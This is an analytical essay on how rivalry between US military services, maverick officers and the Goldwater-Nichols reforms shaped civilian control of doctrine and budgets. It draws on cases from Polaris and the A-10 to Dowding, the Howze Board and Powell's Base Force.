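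The sequence of events within the Polaris case is better evidence that competition can produce doctrine than the comparison with Trident II is. The Air Force rejected limited nuclear attacks until Polaris threatened its mission, then embraced a limited doctrine that favoured its own weapons. That reversal is hard to explain without competition from the Navy. The case is weaker evidence that civilians can start such a competition on purpose, because Eisenhower did not intend to start this one.

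The new doctrines also changed policy less than Cote's summary might suggest. According to Burr, McNamara explicitly rejected finite deterrence in a report to President Kennedy in the autumn of 1961, and the joint war plan still aimed overwhelmingly at Soviet nuclear forces. McNamara promoted counterforce in public, but he dropped his request for a war plan that would spare cities after the chiefs and an expert panel said such a plan would take years. Competition had given civilians a choice between Polaris and Minuteman, but the Kennedy administration expanded the planned Polaris fleet from 19 submarines to 41 and also bought 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Congressional Research Service (1981) concluded that strategic requirements had not dominated the decisions that built the triad.

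### Paying twice for the same missile

The Army's bid for long-range missiles shows that competition can be expensive without giving civilians much choice. *Whose Role is it Anyway?* (Deveraux, 2021), a thesis by an Army major, finds that the Army took advantage of vague wording in 1950 and 1954 agreements that divided missile work among the services. The Army made a good case that long-range missiles would be useful, but never justified why it should be the service to build and operate them.

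In late 1955 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, approved two missiles with a planned range of about 1,500 miles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter. The Navy joined the Jupiter project to adapt the missile for use at sea, but that version was far too large. John Coyle, who worked on the project, called it "monstrous" in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. The Navy left in 1956 to build Polaris. That November Wilson put the Air Force in charge of operating land-based missiles of this range, but Army engineers kept developing Jupiter. After Sputnik the administration put both missiles into production, and the Air Force deployed both in Europe.

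Deveraux concludes that the Pentagon's handling of missiles in the 1950s strained a shrinking budget, held back modernisation of conventional forces and soured relations between the services. He also doubts that a committee of service chiefs can sensibly divide up a new technology, since every member has a stake in the outcome. Some of the spending was still useful, because Army engineers working on Jupiter proved a nose cone that protected the warhead by burning away gradually, a method later missiles adopted.

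A simple calculation helps explain why Polaris was a better use of competition than Jupiter. Suppose a weapon would be worth V if it worked, each attempt to build it costs C, and each has an even chance of success. A second, independent attempt matters only if it works and the first fails, which happens a quarter of the time. It is therefore worth paying for if

0.25 × V > C

so the weapon must be worth more than four times the cost of an attempt. If the two designs share weaknesses, the second is less likely to work when the first has failed. Suppose its chance in that case is only 20 per cent. The second attempt then adds a success just 10 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.2), and the weapon must be worth more than ten times the cost. Thor and Jupiter both burned liquid fuel and used closely related engines from the same manufacturer. Polaris used a different fuel, launched from a different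 place and came with a different theory of deterrence, so it gave civilians much better insurance against the failure of the Air Force's plans.

The calculation counts only working weapons. It omits how competition affects effort and the money spent on failures such as Sea Master, which government auditors cited in 1964 as an example of waste and mismanagement. If Kaplan is right that Sea Master supplied the argument for Polaris, some of that money helped produce a new doctrine. Nobody could have known this in advance, so it is a poor defence of any particular programme.

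### The A-10 and the mission nobody wanted

Competition can also make a service take more interest in a job it already has. American ground troops rely on aircraft to attack enemy forces near them, a mission called close air support. The services' agreements gave most of this work to the Air Force, which preferred fast jets that could also fight other aircraft. In the mid-1960s the Army ordered the Cheyenne, a fast, heavily armed helicopter that could do much of the job. The Air Force saw that it could lose the mission and its funding, and in 1966 it began planning a cheap, tough aircraft devoted to close air support, which became the A-10.

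The Army cancelled the Cheyenne helicopter in 1972, before it entered service, after technical trouble and rising costs. The Air Force chose the A-10 design the following January. The Army thus got an aircraft built around its needs from a rival that had shown little enthusiasm for providing one. The Cheyenne was probably not the only reason for the A-10, since the war in Vietnam had also exposed a shortage of aircraft suited to close air support, and Congress was pressing both services about it.

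Once the Air Force had won the mission, it had less reason to keep investing in it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Harnly, 2024) examines the service's attempt between 2013 and 2016 to retire the A-10 and spend the money on modernising its fleet. The Obama administration supported the plan, but Congress blocked it. Principal–agent theorists generally expect a service with divided civilian masters to gain freedom by playing them off against each other. Harnly finds that divided masters do not reliably give a service more freedom, and that the outcome also depends on who holds legal authority over the decision, party differences, local interests and the strength of the coalitions involved.

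The Army was no longer competing for the mission, and in 2015 its civilian secretary, John McHugh, ruled out taking over the A-10s. Congress could force the Air Force to keep the aircraft, but no other service wanted to replace them with something better. A service's obedience to civilians can also be ambiguous, since in this fight the Air Force was following one set of elected leaders and defying the preferences of another.

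### Innovation through cooperation

A decade after the A-10 contest, the Air Force did change its doctrine to suit the Army, and this time the two services worked together. NATO commanders in the 1970s expected that a Soviet invasion of Western Europe would come in waves. In 1982 the Army adopted a doctrine called AirLand Battle for disrupting the later waves before they reached the front. Much of the territory those waves would cross was beyond the range of the Army's guns, so the Air Force agreed to attack enemy forces that were not yet fighting American troops but were close enough to affect the battle. It also agreed to give Army commanders a say in choosing the targets. The services called these attacks battlefield air interdiction.

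The Air Force usually preferred to pick its own targets, but it gave up some of that independence even though no rival was trying to take the mission. This is a problem for the claim that new doctrine needs rivalry. Generals in both services were worried about Soviet strength, and the heavy losses in the 1973 Arab–Israeli war had shown how destructive modern conventional weapons could be.

The Air Force was still under pressure, though. Its spending on strategic nuclear forces had fallen by about four-fifths between 1962 and 1978, and reformers in Congress and the Pentagon were attacking its expensive new aircraft. Helping the Army strengthened its case for buying them. A service may therefore need a threat to its programmes to innovate, but that threat can come from critics rather than a rival service.

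Peacetime innovations of this kind seem to be very rare, and this one did not last. In the 1991 Gulf War, Army commanders complained that they had too little influence over air targets, and the term later dropped out of Air Force doctrine. Unlike competition, cooperation gave civilians no second plan to compare with the first, though it did give them forces better prepared to fight together.

### Rivalry without civilian control in Japan

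Imperial Japan's army and navy were intense rivals, but this gave civilians little leverage because they could not decide which service won. From 1907 the army planned mainly for war with Russia and the navy for war with the United States, and each used its chosen enemy to justify a larger force. During the Second World War the army even built its own submarines to supply island garrisons.

For long periods, including the years after 1936, Japan's army and navy ministers had to be serving officers. Either service could bring down a government by withdrawing its minister and refusing to supply another. The army did this in 1912, when the cabinet would not pay for two new divisions, and again in 1940 against Prime Minister Mitsumasa Yonai, an admiral. The heads of the two general staffs could take military matters to the emperor without going through the cabinet. Parliament voted on the budget,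 but if it refused to pass one, the government could carry over the previous year's. After war with China began in 1937, a special account put much military spending beyond serious scrutiny.

A Japanese prime minister who tried to reward one service at the other's expense risked losing his government, so the services' competing plans accumulated. In 1936 the government adopted a policy that included both the army's preparations against the Soviet Union and the navy's expansion southwards. An American secretary of defense, by contrast, could cancel a carrier or let the Navy leave a joint missile project. Rivalry increases the power of civilians who already control money and appointments, but it cannot give that control to civilians who lack it.

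### Making the services compete on purpose

Some reformers want the defence secretary to use this power deliberately. *Interservice rivalries* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes that the secretary have the services compete to solve real operational problems. The winners would get more money to carry out their ideas. CNAS argues that officials build most defence budgets from the bottom up, programme by programme, and that every programme has strong defenders whether or not it fits current strategy. This makes it hard to move money, so each budget looks much like the last.

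The contest would have to pose a problem without prescribing the weapon. A competition to build the best medium-range missile invites duplicates like Thor and Jupiter, but services asked to protect a nuclear force from surprise attack could propose something as different as Polaris. The secretary would also need judges who could compare very different proposals. Neither the services nor a committee of their chiefs could judge impartially, and a civilian office might favour whichever proposal was easiest to measure.

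The prize has to outweigh what a service risks by competing. Suppose a service has an even chance of winning $2 billion, but its proposal would show that one of its existing programmes, worth $1.5 billion to it, is unnecessary. The expected prize is only $1 billion, so the service would do better to submit a harmless proposal. Money may not be enough anyway, as the Marine Corps showed when it resisted having its own special operations command.

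The services could also collude by dividing the problem among themselves and submitting a joint answer that benefits them all. A service that loses can appeal to Congress, which may restore the money. Congress kept the A-10 flying, for example, against the wishes of both the Air Force and the president. Eisenhower's unplanned contest worked partly because the Navy's budget share had been shrinking for years and the Navy had good reason to expect further losses. A secretary who expects to leave office within a few years would struggle to make a staged contest as convincing.

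## How civilians use maverick officers

A defence secretary who cannot get the services to compete can look for maverick allies inside one of them. Barry Posen thinks civilians can use these officers to push a reluctant service into changing. Stephen Rosen thinks that civilians can do very little for a maverick, and that doctrine changes when officers the service already respects decide to change it.

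### Posen's argument

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Posen compared the German Blitzkrieg, the British air defence system and the French army's defensive doctrine (often associated with the forts of the Maginot Line), all developed between the world wars. His argument starts with how large organisations behave. A service trains its people, buys its equipment and promotes its officers to suit one way of fighting. A new doctrine upsets all of this, and nobody can be sure before the next war that it will work, so services left to themselves tend to keep the doctrine they have.

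Civilians usually let the military services make their own plans. When a foreign threat grows, though, politicians have reason to ask whether a service's plans fit the war they are worried about. They may conclude that the plans do not, but they seldom know enough to draw up better ones. An officer who already disagrees with the service can draw up new plans for them, and the politicians can give that officer the authority to carry them out.

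On this account, France kept a bad doctrine because its politicians left the army alone, while Britain and Germany adopted new doctrines because their politicians intervened. The German case is open to doubt because the historian Douglas Porch, whom Gallo (2018) cites in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, dates Germany's doctrine of mobile warfare to the 1920s, before Hitler came to power.

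Gallo also doubts that services are as rigid as Posen thinks. The US Army changed its doctrine five times between 1945 and 2001, and only one of those changes came in wartime. Three of the five fundamentally altered how the Army planned to fight, and Gallo finds that civilians rarely intervened to compel such changes. Posen has since accepted that a service may revise its doctrine to keep civilians from interfering. If so, civilians can influence doctrine without visibly intervening. Posen's theory can then account for the changes Gallo describes, but it becomes much harder to test.

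Maverick officers are the least developed part of Posen's theory. Gallo complains that Posen explains little about what these officers want or how civilians protect them once they have defied their own service.

### Bombers, fighters and Hugh Dowding

The Royal Air Force (RAF) had good reasons to prefer bombers. In the First World War, Britain deployed 200 fighters and 450 anti-aircraft guns against German raids, but its defences accounted for less than a third of the bombers Germany lost, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System*. Defenders struggled to find and intercept a raid in time. Hugh Trenchard, who founded the RAF, championed offensive bombing, and the military historian Allan Mallinson writes that few officers were promoted without embracing this doctrine.

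Politicians liked the doctrine too, partly because an air force was much cheaper than an army. The politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the bomber would always get through. So for most of the period, the civilians whom Posen expects to correct the military agreed with it.

By 1937 Germany was building aircraft so quickly that Britain could hardly afford to match its bomber force. Sir Thomas Inskip, the Minister for Co-ordination of Defence, reviewed the spending plans that year and decided that the RAF should put fighters first. He thought Britain should confront Germany with the risk of a long war and did not need to deliver a knockout blow. Fighters were also cheaper and quicker to build than bombers. Many in the RAF were unhappy, but in 1938 the government cut bomber production and raised fighter production.

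A growing threat had led Inskip, a civilian, to overrule a reluctant service, much as Posen expects. But he could compare the price of a fighter and a bomber without a dissident air marshal's help, and The Strategy Bridge attributes his decision largely to economics. He needed experts to work out how fighters could find the bombers, because they were of little use otherwise.

Henry Tizard, a chemist who advised the Air Ministry, led a small committee that had been working on air defence since the mid-1930s. The plan was for radar stations to detect approaching aircraft, staff to cross-check the reports for errors, and a communications network to pass the results to fighter commanders, who could then send squadrons to the right place. Air Marshal Hugh Dowding had run the RAF's research and development, where he produced the specifications for the Hurricane and Spitfire fighters. In 1936 he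 became the first head of Fighter Command. He kept his officers in close touch with Tizard's committee and turned its experiments into a working system, which helped the RAF defeat the German air force over Britain in 1940.

Much of this work began before Inskip's review. The RAF formed a command to defend British airspace in 1925 and set up Fighter Command in 1936. Inskip gave the work money and priority that the RAF's leaders would rather have given to bombers.

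Whether Dowding was a maverick depends on whether the word describes an officer's opinions or his position. His opinions were unpopular. Mallinson counts him among the few senior officers who doubted the bomber doctrine. Jamie Sculerati, a retired American colonel who reviewed LaSaine's biography *Air Officer Commanding* (2018), writes that friction with Trenchard kept Dowding in training units for the last two years of the First World War. But Dowding was also one of the most senior men in the RAF, and Braun, in *The Command and Leadership Competence of Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding*, writes that Dowding expected to become its head.

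The RAF itself, rather than civilians, gave Dowding Fighter Command, and according to Sculerati the posting was meant to ease him into retirement. Britain seems to have got the right man partly because his service undervalued the job. Posen's theory might instead lead one to expect civilians to find such an officer in an obscure post and promote him over his superiors' objections.

Civilian backing did not help him much afterwards either. The RAF replaced him soon after the Battle of Britain. Winston Churchill, by then prime minister, saved him from immediate retirement by sending him to the United States to evaluate aviation technology, but he had to retire soon after returning.

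### Rosen's objection

Rosen examined 21 military innovations in *Winning the Next War* (1991) and concluded that power inside a service comes from control over promotions. In Gallo's summary, change begins when senior officers develop a new "theory of victory", an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it. They need younger officers to practise the new way of fighting. Ambitious officers avoid a speciality that cannot take them to the top, so the senior officers must open a path to high rank for those who take it up. The new doctrine takes hold as these officers rise and replace the previous generation.

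A minister can back a maverick but, as an outsider, cannot make other officers regard the maverick as legitimate. Rosen thinks civilians succeed only when they promote something that respected senior officers already favour.

The US Navy's move from battleships to aircraft carriers is one of Rosen's cases. In 1926 Congress reserved command of carriers for aviators, so a young pilot could hope to captain a major warship. Ernest King, who later led the Navy in the Second World War, qualified for carrier command by learning to fly in his late forties. Civilians wrote this path into law, which suggests they are less helpless than Rosen implies. More recently, the US Air Force created two new career fields for drone operations, according to Small Wars Journal.

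Promotion is a slow way to change doctrine. Gallo notes that two of the three peacetime innovations Rosen studied took more than twenty years. Inskip had less than two years before Britain was at war, so he could not have waited for a generation of fighter pilots to become air marshals.

Rosen's explanation of how services change is also stronger than his explanation of why they do. He traces new theories of victory to senior officers' perception that the international situation has changed, a trigger close to the one in Posen's theory. Rosen and Posen disagree mainly about who responds to the change and who can make a service go along.

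### The Howze Board, 1962

Both men can find some support in the US Army's adoption of helicopter warfare. In April 1954 Major General James Gavin published "Cavalry, and I Don't Mean Horses" in *Harper's*. Cavalry had been useful because it moved faster than other troops, but it lost that advantage once the whole army moved by motor vehicle. Gavin thought aircraft, including helicopters, could restore it. According to *The Airborne Mafia*, a history of the Army's parachute officers and their influence, he sent the article straight to the publisher to avoid Defense Department censorship.

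Gavin was an insider who held senior posts on the Army staff, and he chose Hamilton Howze, a well-connected former horse cavalryman, to direct Army aviation. Howze learned to fly when he was already a general. Meanwhile, at the Army's aviation school in Alabama, Colonel Jay Vanderpool's small team mounted machine guns and rockets on helicopters, working nights and weekends with borrowed and occasionally stolen equipment. They based their manual on the 1936 one for horse cavalry, partly so that elderly generals would understand it. A demonstration won over General Maxwell Taylor, the head of the Army.

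Yet in 1961 the Army still had no airmobile division, meaning one that could move and fight mainly by air. That November it sent McNamara its plans for buying aircraft. Stockfisch (1994), in *The 1962 Howze Board and Army Combat Developments*, a RAND history written for the Army, reports that the Army praised aviation in the plans but requested surprisingly few aircraft. Robert Williams, an Army aviator and one of the main supporters of the airmobile concept, later called the Army's paper "pretty sad".

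An analyst in McNamara's office criticised the plans and began drafting a reply. Stuart's *Air Concepts on a Collision Course?* quotes a memorandum from the Pentagon comptroller's office that described the Army as "reluctant to adopt" aviation "wholeheartedly". After the analyst talked with Army aviators, the draft became two memorandums, which McNamara signed on 19 April 1962. In one, he ordered the Army to rethink its aviation needs by 1 September. In the other, he suggested nine people to run the review, including Howze and Williams, and asked the Army's civilian secretary, Elvis Stahr, to protect bold ideas from "veto or dilution by conservative staff review".

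The Army put Howze in charge of a board of nearly 300 people, and he had about 150 aircraft for field trials. In one trial, an infantry company with enough helicopters to carry a single platoon crossed four miles of wooded mountains and attacked within an hour. On foot, this would have taken 24 hours. The board recommended turning five of the Army's 16 active divisions into air assault divisions. Each would have 459 aircraft instead of about 100, and 1,000 ground vehicles instead of 3,452.

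McNamara had told the Army it could become more mobile without extra money. The board's programme would have cost $4.2 billion more over five years, even after saving nearly $2 billion on vehicles. Gallo cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who thought outsiders who propose a change to an organisation tend to underestimate what it will cost the organisation.

Rosen can point out that respected generals had been promoting the idea for eight years before McNamara acted. Their followers also prospered. Williams was a brigadier general by the time the board met and eventually became a lieutenant general. Fardink, who interviewed him in 2008, reports that an Army aviation association calls him the "Father of Army Aviation". John Tolson, who worked for Gavin in the 1950s, later commanded an airmobile division in Vietnam and wrote the Army's official history of airmobility. The winners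 wrote much of the history, so it may make the idea's success look more natural than it was.

Posen can point out that the Army had the officers, the experiments and a sympathetic chief in those eight years but did not create the division. McNamara noted that the Army had already studied airmobile divisions without acting on the studies. In his memorandums, he took the question away from the staff that had delayed it and gave it to people who were keen on the idea.

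The evidence fits a combination of the two theories better than either alone. McNamara joined an argument the Army was already having and let one side run the inquiry. He got a worked-out doctrine because Gavin and his followers had spent years preparing one, but their seniority alone had not got it adopted. Captain Bradd Hayes, a naval officer who compared several innovations for the Pentagon in 1994, also found that no single theory dominated.

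President Kennedy's attempt to make the same Army take counterinsurgency seriously shows how much the senior supporters mattered. Kennedy pushed hard, but the Army gave counterinsurgency to its special forces, which it treated as peripheral, and fought in Vietnam largely as it had planned to fight elsewhere. Rosen would blame the lack of powerful backers inside the Army. The political scientist Deborah Avant argues instead that the president and Congress shared control of the Army and neither could supervise it closely. Both explanations may be right, although divided control did not stop McNamara from promoting helicopters.

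The board's report did not settle the matter. The Air Force, which had long disputed the Army's right to its own combat aircraft, set up a rival board to refute it. In February 1963 the Army formed a test division, the 11th Air Assault Division. Graves, in *Transforming the Force*, traces the air assault doctrine that the Army used in Vietnam to this division. Stockfisch thinks a final decision would have been difficult, because most of the testing had been improvised. Then the United States sent ground troops to Vietnam, and in 1965 the Army renamed the division the 1st Cavalry Division (Airmobile) and sent it to fight. For this reason Gallo does not consider airmobility a good example of peacetime innovation. It is better evidence of how an idea gets a serious trial than of how a service comes to accept it.

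### What a maverick needs

A maverick needs to know the subject at least as well as the officers who defend the prevailing doctrine, and he needs his own evidence. Dowding had run aircraft research, and the Army aviators had spent years flying and arming helicopters. An officer who can only reinterpret the staff's figures is easier to dismiss. Independent evidence may be harder to get if mavericks and the staff rely on the same AI tools.

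Mavericks also need protection long before any civilian has heard of them. If the RAF promoted few officers who doubted the bomber, a minister looking for a senior doubter in 1937 had few to choose from. Dowding's years in research may have helped his career survive, since many RAF officers saw that work as a dead end and had less reason to fight over it. Civilians can protect an officer later, but a minister's open support may make other officers trust him less. Howze avoided this problem because Gavin and Taylor backed him before McNamara did.

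Officers can reach civilians informally. The Army aviators reached McNamara through an analyst several levels below him, and Dowding worked with civilian scientists on Tizard's committee. McNamara's analysts later cited the two memorandums as proof that their office brought younger officers' ideas to the secretary's attention. But officers can also use this access to advance their own interests, so civilians who listen to a maverick still face a principal–agent problem, with the maverick as the agent. The Howze Board's plan would have raised the number of Army aviators from 11,500 to 20,800, and many of the people who wrote it were aviators.

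A record that lets civilians tell insight from error is the hardest thing to supply, because a crank may be as confident as a visionary and just as unpopular with his superiors. A reputation for independent thinking is a poor guide. Dowding, who was right about air defence, also became a committed spiritualist. The Howze Board was right that helicopters could change how infantry fought, but it also proposed a generation of new equipment for 1975, much of which the Army still lacked when Stockfisch wrote in 1994.

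Trials can help civilians judge dissenting proposals if unsound ones are likely to fail. Suppose one dissenting proposal in ten is sound, and a fair trial passes 80 per cent of sound proposals and 20 per cent of unsound ones. Passing one trial raises the chance that a proposal is sound from 10 per cent to about 31 per cent, and passing a second, independent trial raises it to 64 per cent. If the proposal's supporters instead run a trial that passes every sound proposal and 80 per cent of unsound ones, a pass raises the chance only to about 12 per cent.

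McNamara had let the supporters of helicopters run the trials. Howze later described them as tactical experimentation rather than scientific tests, and he doubted the results of the board's war games even though they favoured his side. Stockfisch thinks that the trials were much better than nothing, but that the Army could have begun a long series of measured field tests in the mid-1950s. McNamara would then have had years of results to consult, including some from before he chose a side.

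## What happened when rival services were brought together

Several countries have reduced the independence of their armed services, usually to make them fight better together. Their experience is the best available evidence on what civilians lose when rivalry weakens. The United States strengthened its joint institutions in 1986 but kept its services separate. Canada merged its services into a single force in 1968, and Israel has had one General Staff over its land, air and sea forces since 1948.

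### Iran, Grenada and the Act of 1986

In April 1980 the United States tried to rescue the Americans held hostage in Tehran. Army commandos flew to a desert airstrip in Air Force transport planes to meet Navy helicopters flown mostly by Marines. Eight helicopters set out, but only five were fit to go on, one fewer than the plan required, so the force turned back. As it was leaving, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight men died. An official review under Admiral James Holloway criticised the improvised command arrangements and the lack of a full rehearsal. Air Force pilots with more relevant experience had been available. But dust and mechanical failure were much of the reason the mission failed, and better cooperation would not have prevented either.

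In October 1983 American forces invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada. They won quickly, but Army units ashore struggled to reach Navy ships by radio, and Navy aircraft attacked an Army command post by mistake, wounding 17 soldiers.

Reformers blamed the services' control over operations. The 1958 law had removed the service chiefs from the chain of command. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Campaign for Goldwater-Nichols*, the defence secretary's directive on the new system made this unclear by stating that orders ran through the Joint Chiefs, which was not in the law.

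Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. *Bad Idea*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three main reforms. The Act raised the chairman above the other Joint Chiefs, shifted power from the services to the commanders who run operations, and required officers to serve in a joint post before becoming generals or admirals. The chairman became the president's principal military adviser, a role the chiefs had held as a committee, and could decide when to consult the rest. A chief who disagrees can still submit a dissent, which the chairman must pass on.

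The wish for unified military advice was much older. Congress created the chairman's post in 1949, and the Atlantic Council's *Roles of the Chairman and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2023) explains that the post was meant to give presidents a consensus, so that they would not have to sort through the chiefs' differing views. That is a loss if civilians learn from those differences.

The promotion rule may matter as much as the chairman's new powers. If Rosen is right that officers follow the path to high rank, the rule gives ambitious ones a reason to get along with the other services.

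### Fighting together and advising together

Few critics of jointness want the services to go back to using incompatible radios, as they did in Grenada. Armed Forces Journal's *Conformity needs competition* (2006) says the Goldwater-Nichols Act succeeded most in military operations, because it gave commanders authority to match their responsibilities. The article objects to a different kind of jointness, in which planners build all the forces around one dominant idea and no service has prepared an alternative if that idea is wrong. Before the Second World War, for example, the US Army had no interest in landing troops on defended beaches. It later carried out more and larger landings than the Marine Corps, with doctrine and equipment it could borrow because the Marines had built their service around that mission.

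CSIS makes much the same distinction. It accepts joint command of operations but criticizes "management jointness", meaning cooperation among the services over budgets and policy. The distinction makes sense because rival plans are useful only until civilians have decided, and a service that acts on its own in battle can get people killed.

Samuel Huntington once praised open competition between the services but later favoured a more unified military. In *Defense organization and military strategy*, Huntington (1984) wrote that the Defense Department was not organised as well as it should be to deter or win a war, and that almost everyone in the debate agreed except Navy admirals and Marine generals. Wills (2026), in *Samuel Huntington and the U.S. Navy*, reports that Huntington strongly supported Goldwater-Nichols and criticised "servicism", preferring a broader joint military view. His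 change of mind is less surprising because he was asking a different question. In 1961 he had asked how rivalry affected the balance between officers and civilians, and in 1984 he was asking whether the forces could fight, so both of his answers may be right. The rivalry had also changed. The service chiefs had been settling many disputes in private for about twenty years, so keeping their committee as it was would not have preserved the open competition he had praised.

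Wills thinks Huntington's later views undermined his earlier ones. He argues that the joint system gave the Navy less say and helped produce unsatisfactory ships, including the Littoral Combat Ship. But the Navy's advocates have an interest in blaming someone else for that ship, and Admiral Vern Clark was one of its main champions while he was head of the Navy.

### How agreement turns into collusion

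Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, once worked for Bill Nichols, the congressman whose name is on the Act. In *Who Really Controls the Military?*, an American University interview about her book *Managing the Military* (2022), she says the chiefs united against McNamara because he was skilled at using their open arguments to pick winners. Once they argued in private, they could have made hard choices, such as giving a mission to the service that did it best. But no chief outranked the others, so they shared budget cuts equally and shared any new missions too.

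Congress hoped to end this collusion by giving the chairman enough power to force choices on the chiefs. Weiner doubts that this worked, because a chairman needs the chiefs' cooperation to get anything done and so has a strong incentive never to side with the president against their collective advice. He can simply call the same old bargain "joint." Sapolsky similarly argues, in Wilson Quarterly's summary, that the services opposed the Act and then adopted jointness to protect themselves from civilians who might play them off against each other.

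When each service gets a fixed share of the budget, it has no financial reward for criticising the others. Suppose three services have equal budgets and the Navy knows that the Air Force is wasting $9 billion. If the secretary will move that money to whichever service makes the best case, and the Navy has a one-in-three chance of getting it, speaking up is worth $3 billion to the Navy on average. If the shares are fixed and the secretary responds by cutting the total budget by $9 billion, each service loses $3 billion, including the Navy.

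CSIS compares the services to a price-fixing cartel, in which some members have more reason to cheat than others. The National Interest's *Strategy vs. Jointness* describes Army leaders in the early 2010s defending constant budget shares as the country was losing interest in long ground wars. General Norton Schwartz, the head of the Air Force, said he would accept unequal pain for the services if a new strategy required it, and his service stood to gain from such a strategy.

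The services may share out senior jobs in the same way. Rumbaugh (2014), in *The Best Man for the Job?*, recorded which service held each major operational command in each year. Before 1986 most commands belonged by custom to one service. Donald Rumsfeld, who became defence secretary in 2001, set out to break what remained of that custom. During his tenure the Army and Navy each held 18 command-years, the Air Force 19 and the Marine Corps 8. The record since 1986 fits a rule that gives the Army, Navy and Air Force three commands in ten each and the Marine Corps one. Rumbaugh admits that this does not prove the services' political power causes the balance, but he thinks chance is a very unlikely explanation.

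### The Base Force

General Colin Powell became chairman in October 1989 and used the Act's powers much more fully than his predecessor had. He expected the end of the Cold War to bring demands for deep cuts, and he wanted to set a minimum size for American forces, which he called the Base Force. In August 1990 President George H. W. Bush announced that the active force would be 25 per cent smaller by 1995.

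Powell imposed the Base Force plan on the services instead of starting from a deal among them. *The Development of the Base Force, 1989-1992*, an official history (Jaffe, 1993), shows that he presented his ideas to the president a week before he told the service chiefs about that briefing. Most of the chiefs thought the cuts went too far, but he did not ask them to vote. They said little at a meeting in February 1990, and afterwards they would argue their positions only one at a time with Powell, which kept each service's plans safe from the others' criticism.

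The chiefs united later, when the plan had to get through Congress. Snider (1993) interviewed many of the participants for *Strategy, Forces and Budgets*. The Air Force's planning suggested it could accept a 40 per cent cut in conventional forces spread over seven or eight years. The other services disagreed about how deep the cut should be. But all the services backed 25 per cent, because they thought Congress would treat a bigger offer as an opening bid. One chief said "it would have been pocketed while they asked for more."

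A legislator who wanted a smaller force would have found the Air Force's calculation very useful. A service fighting for its share of the budget might have volunteered it, along with reasons why the Army and Navy could shrink too. But the defence secretary, Richard Cheney, sided with the chiefs and wanted to lead the debate before Congress did. The united front gave him more power and elected legislators less, so whether it weakened civilian control depends partly on whether that means control by the secretary or by Congress.

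Jaffe's figures for active-duty personnel under the Base Force look quite different from the equal cut that writers often describe. Feaver (2023), in *Review Essay 84*, calls the Base Force a 25 per cent reduction in the whole budget, "applied proportionally to each of the services." The Air Force's starting personnel figure here is the total minus the other three services' figures.

| Active-duty personnel | 1989 | Planned for 1995 | Change |
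|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 760,000 | 535,500 | −30% |
| Air Force | about 563,000 | 437,200 | −22% |
| Navy | 587,000 | 509,700 | −13% |
| Marine Corps | 197,000 | 170,600 | −13% |
| Total | about 2,107,000 | 1,653,000 | −22% |

The Army lost more than twice as large a share of its people as the Navy, which is hard to describe as an even cut, though the services' budgets may have changed less than their head counts. Cheney told congressional negotiators that forces 25 per cent smaller would cost only 10 per cent less.

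Congress had its own analysts to check that claim. According to Snider, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that such a reduction should save between 17 and 27 per cent. Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and his staff then spent two years arguing for a smaller force. Congress still adopted almost all of the administration's plan, except for the cuts to the reserves. Sapolsky would expect this result when civilians have good numbers but no generals on their side. Snider gives more weight to the weak economy, which made members of Congress reluctant to lose military jobs in their districts.

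Paul Wolfowitz, Cheney's under secretary for policy, ran a separate study that started from several possible futures for the world and arrived at almost the same force as Powell. Snider says that until both studies were finished, the only contact between the teams was between Powell and Wolfowitz. Jaffe, however, reports that the man running Wolfowitz's study consulted the two generals who were developing Powell's plan, one about strategy and the other about the size of the force. If she is right, the studies were less independent than they seemed, and their agreement was much weaker evidence for the plan.

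Fay (2016), in *Exploring the Politics of Military Doctrine*, thinks this led to a decade of stagnation. In his account, the chiefs accepted smaller forces to avoid more fundamental change, then together blocked civilian attempts to alter doctrine until the War on Terror. Judging by the figures in Kaufmann's *Assessing the Base Force* (1992), the plan was cautious. The forces it proposed would cost 27 per cent less by 1997 than those of 1990, although containing the Soviet Union had taken up more than half the defence budget.

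Fay goes too far in saying that the Base Force involved no change in force structure. The plan cut some kinds of forces much more than others, and the strategy behind it shifted from global war with the Soviet Union to regional wars. His claim that doctrine didn't change is better supported, but collusion is only one possible reason. The United States won the 1991 Gulf War quickly with the forces and methods it already had, and few organisations overhaul themselves after such a success.

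### How much power the services kept

Weiner argues that the chairman's power depends on the service chiefs' support, although Powell's success made many people think that the chairman now dominated the services. She finds this dependence in three episodes: the Base Force, Rumsfeld's attempt to transform the military after 2001, and the budget cuts under President Obama. Powell, she argues, never made the services accept anything they did not want, and he retreated on roles and missions. Goldwater-Nichols requires the chairman to report on roles and missions at least every three years, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (1993) has a transcript of Powell presenting his report.

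Feaver finds much of this convincing but points out that all three cases are about money. Nobody expected the Act to end the services' control over building their own forces, so her argument was most likely to succeed in these cases. He thinks she might have judged differently if she had looked at the Gulf War, the Iraq War and the Syrian civil war, in which chairmen acted with considerable freedom from the chiefs. He also wonders whether Powell gave way to the services over the Base Force or simply agreed with them.

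Jaffe's history provides some evidence on that last question. In November 1989 Powell wanted a Navy of 400,000 people and a Marine Corps of no more than 150,000, but the 1995 plan had about 510,000 and 171,000. His own staff's analysis accounts for some of the increase, but by the spring of 1990 he still wanted deeper cuts than his briefing proposed and held back to avoid more resistance, which supports Weiner. But the Army asked for 14 active divisions and got 12, and the head of the Marine Corps fought for 180,000 people and lost. The services could evidently bargain with a strong chairman but not veto his plan.

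Feaver's case looks stronger on operations. National Review's *Hegseth's Pentagon Reshuffle Makes Little Operational Difference* argues that the war with Iran showed that the Joint Staff has much more power than the service chiefs. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed General Randy George, the head of the Army, with little effect on operations.

Presidents can still hear competing military views about a war, but those views now tend not to come from the services. Feaver notes that the main disagreements within the military are between regional commanders and Washington, or among the commanders. Competing views can also come from individual officers. During the 2009 review of Afghanistan strategy, according to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), General James Cartwright helped develop an option with fewer troops than the other senior officers wanted. He was vice chairman of the Joint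 Chiefs, a post Goldwater-Nichols had created. Obama did not choose that option, and in 2011 he passed Cartwright over for chairman.

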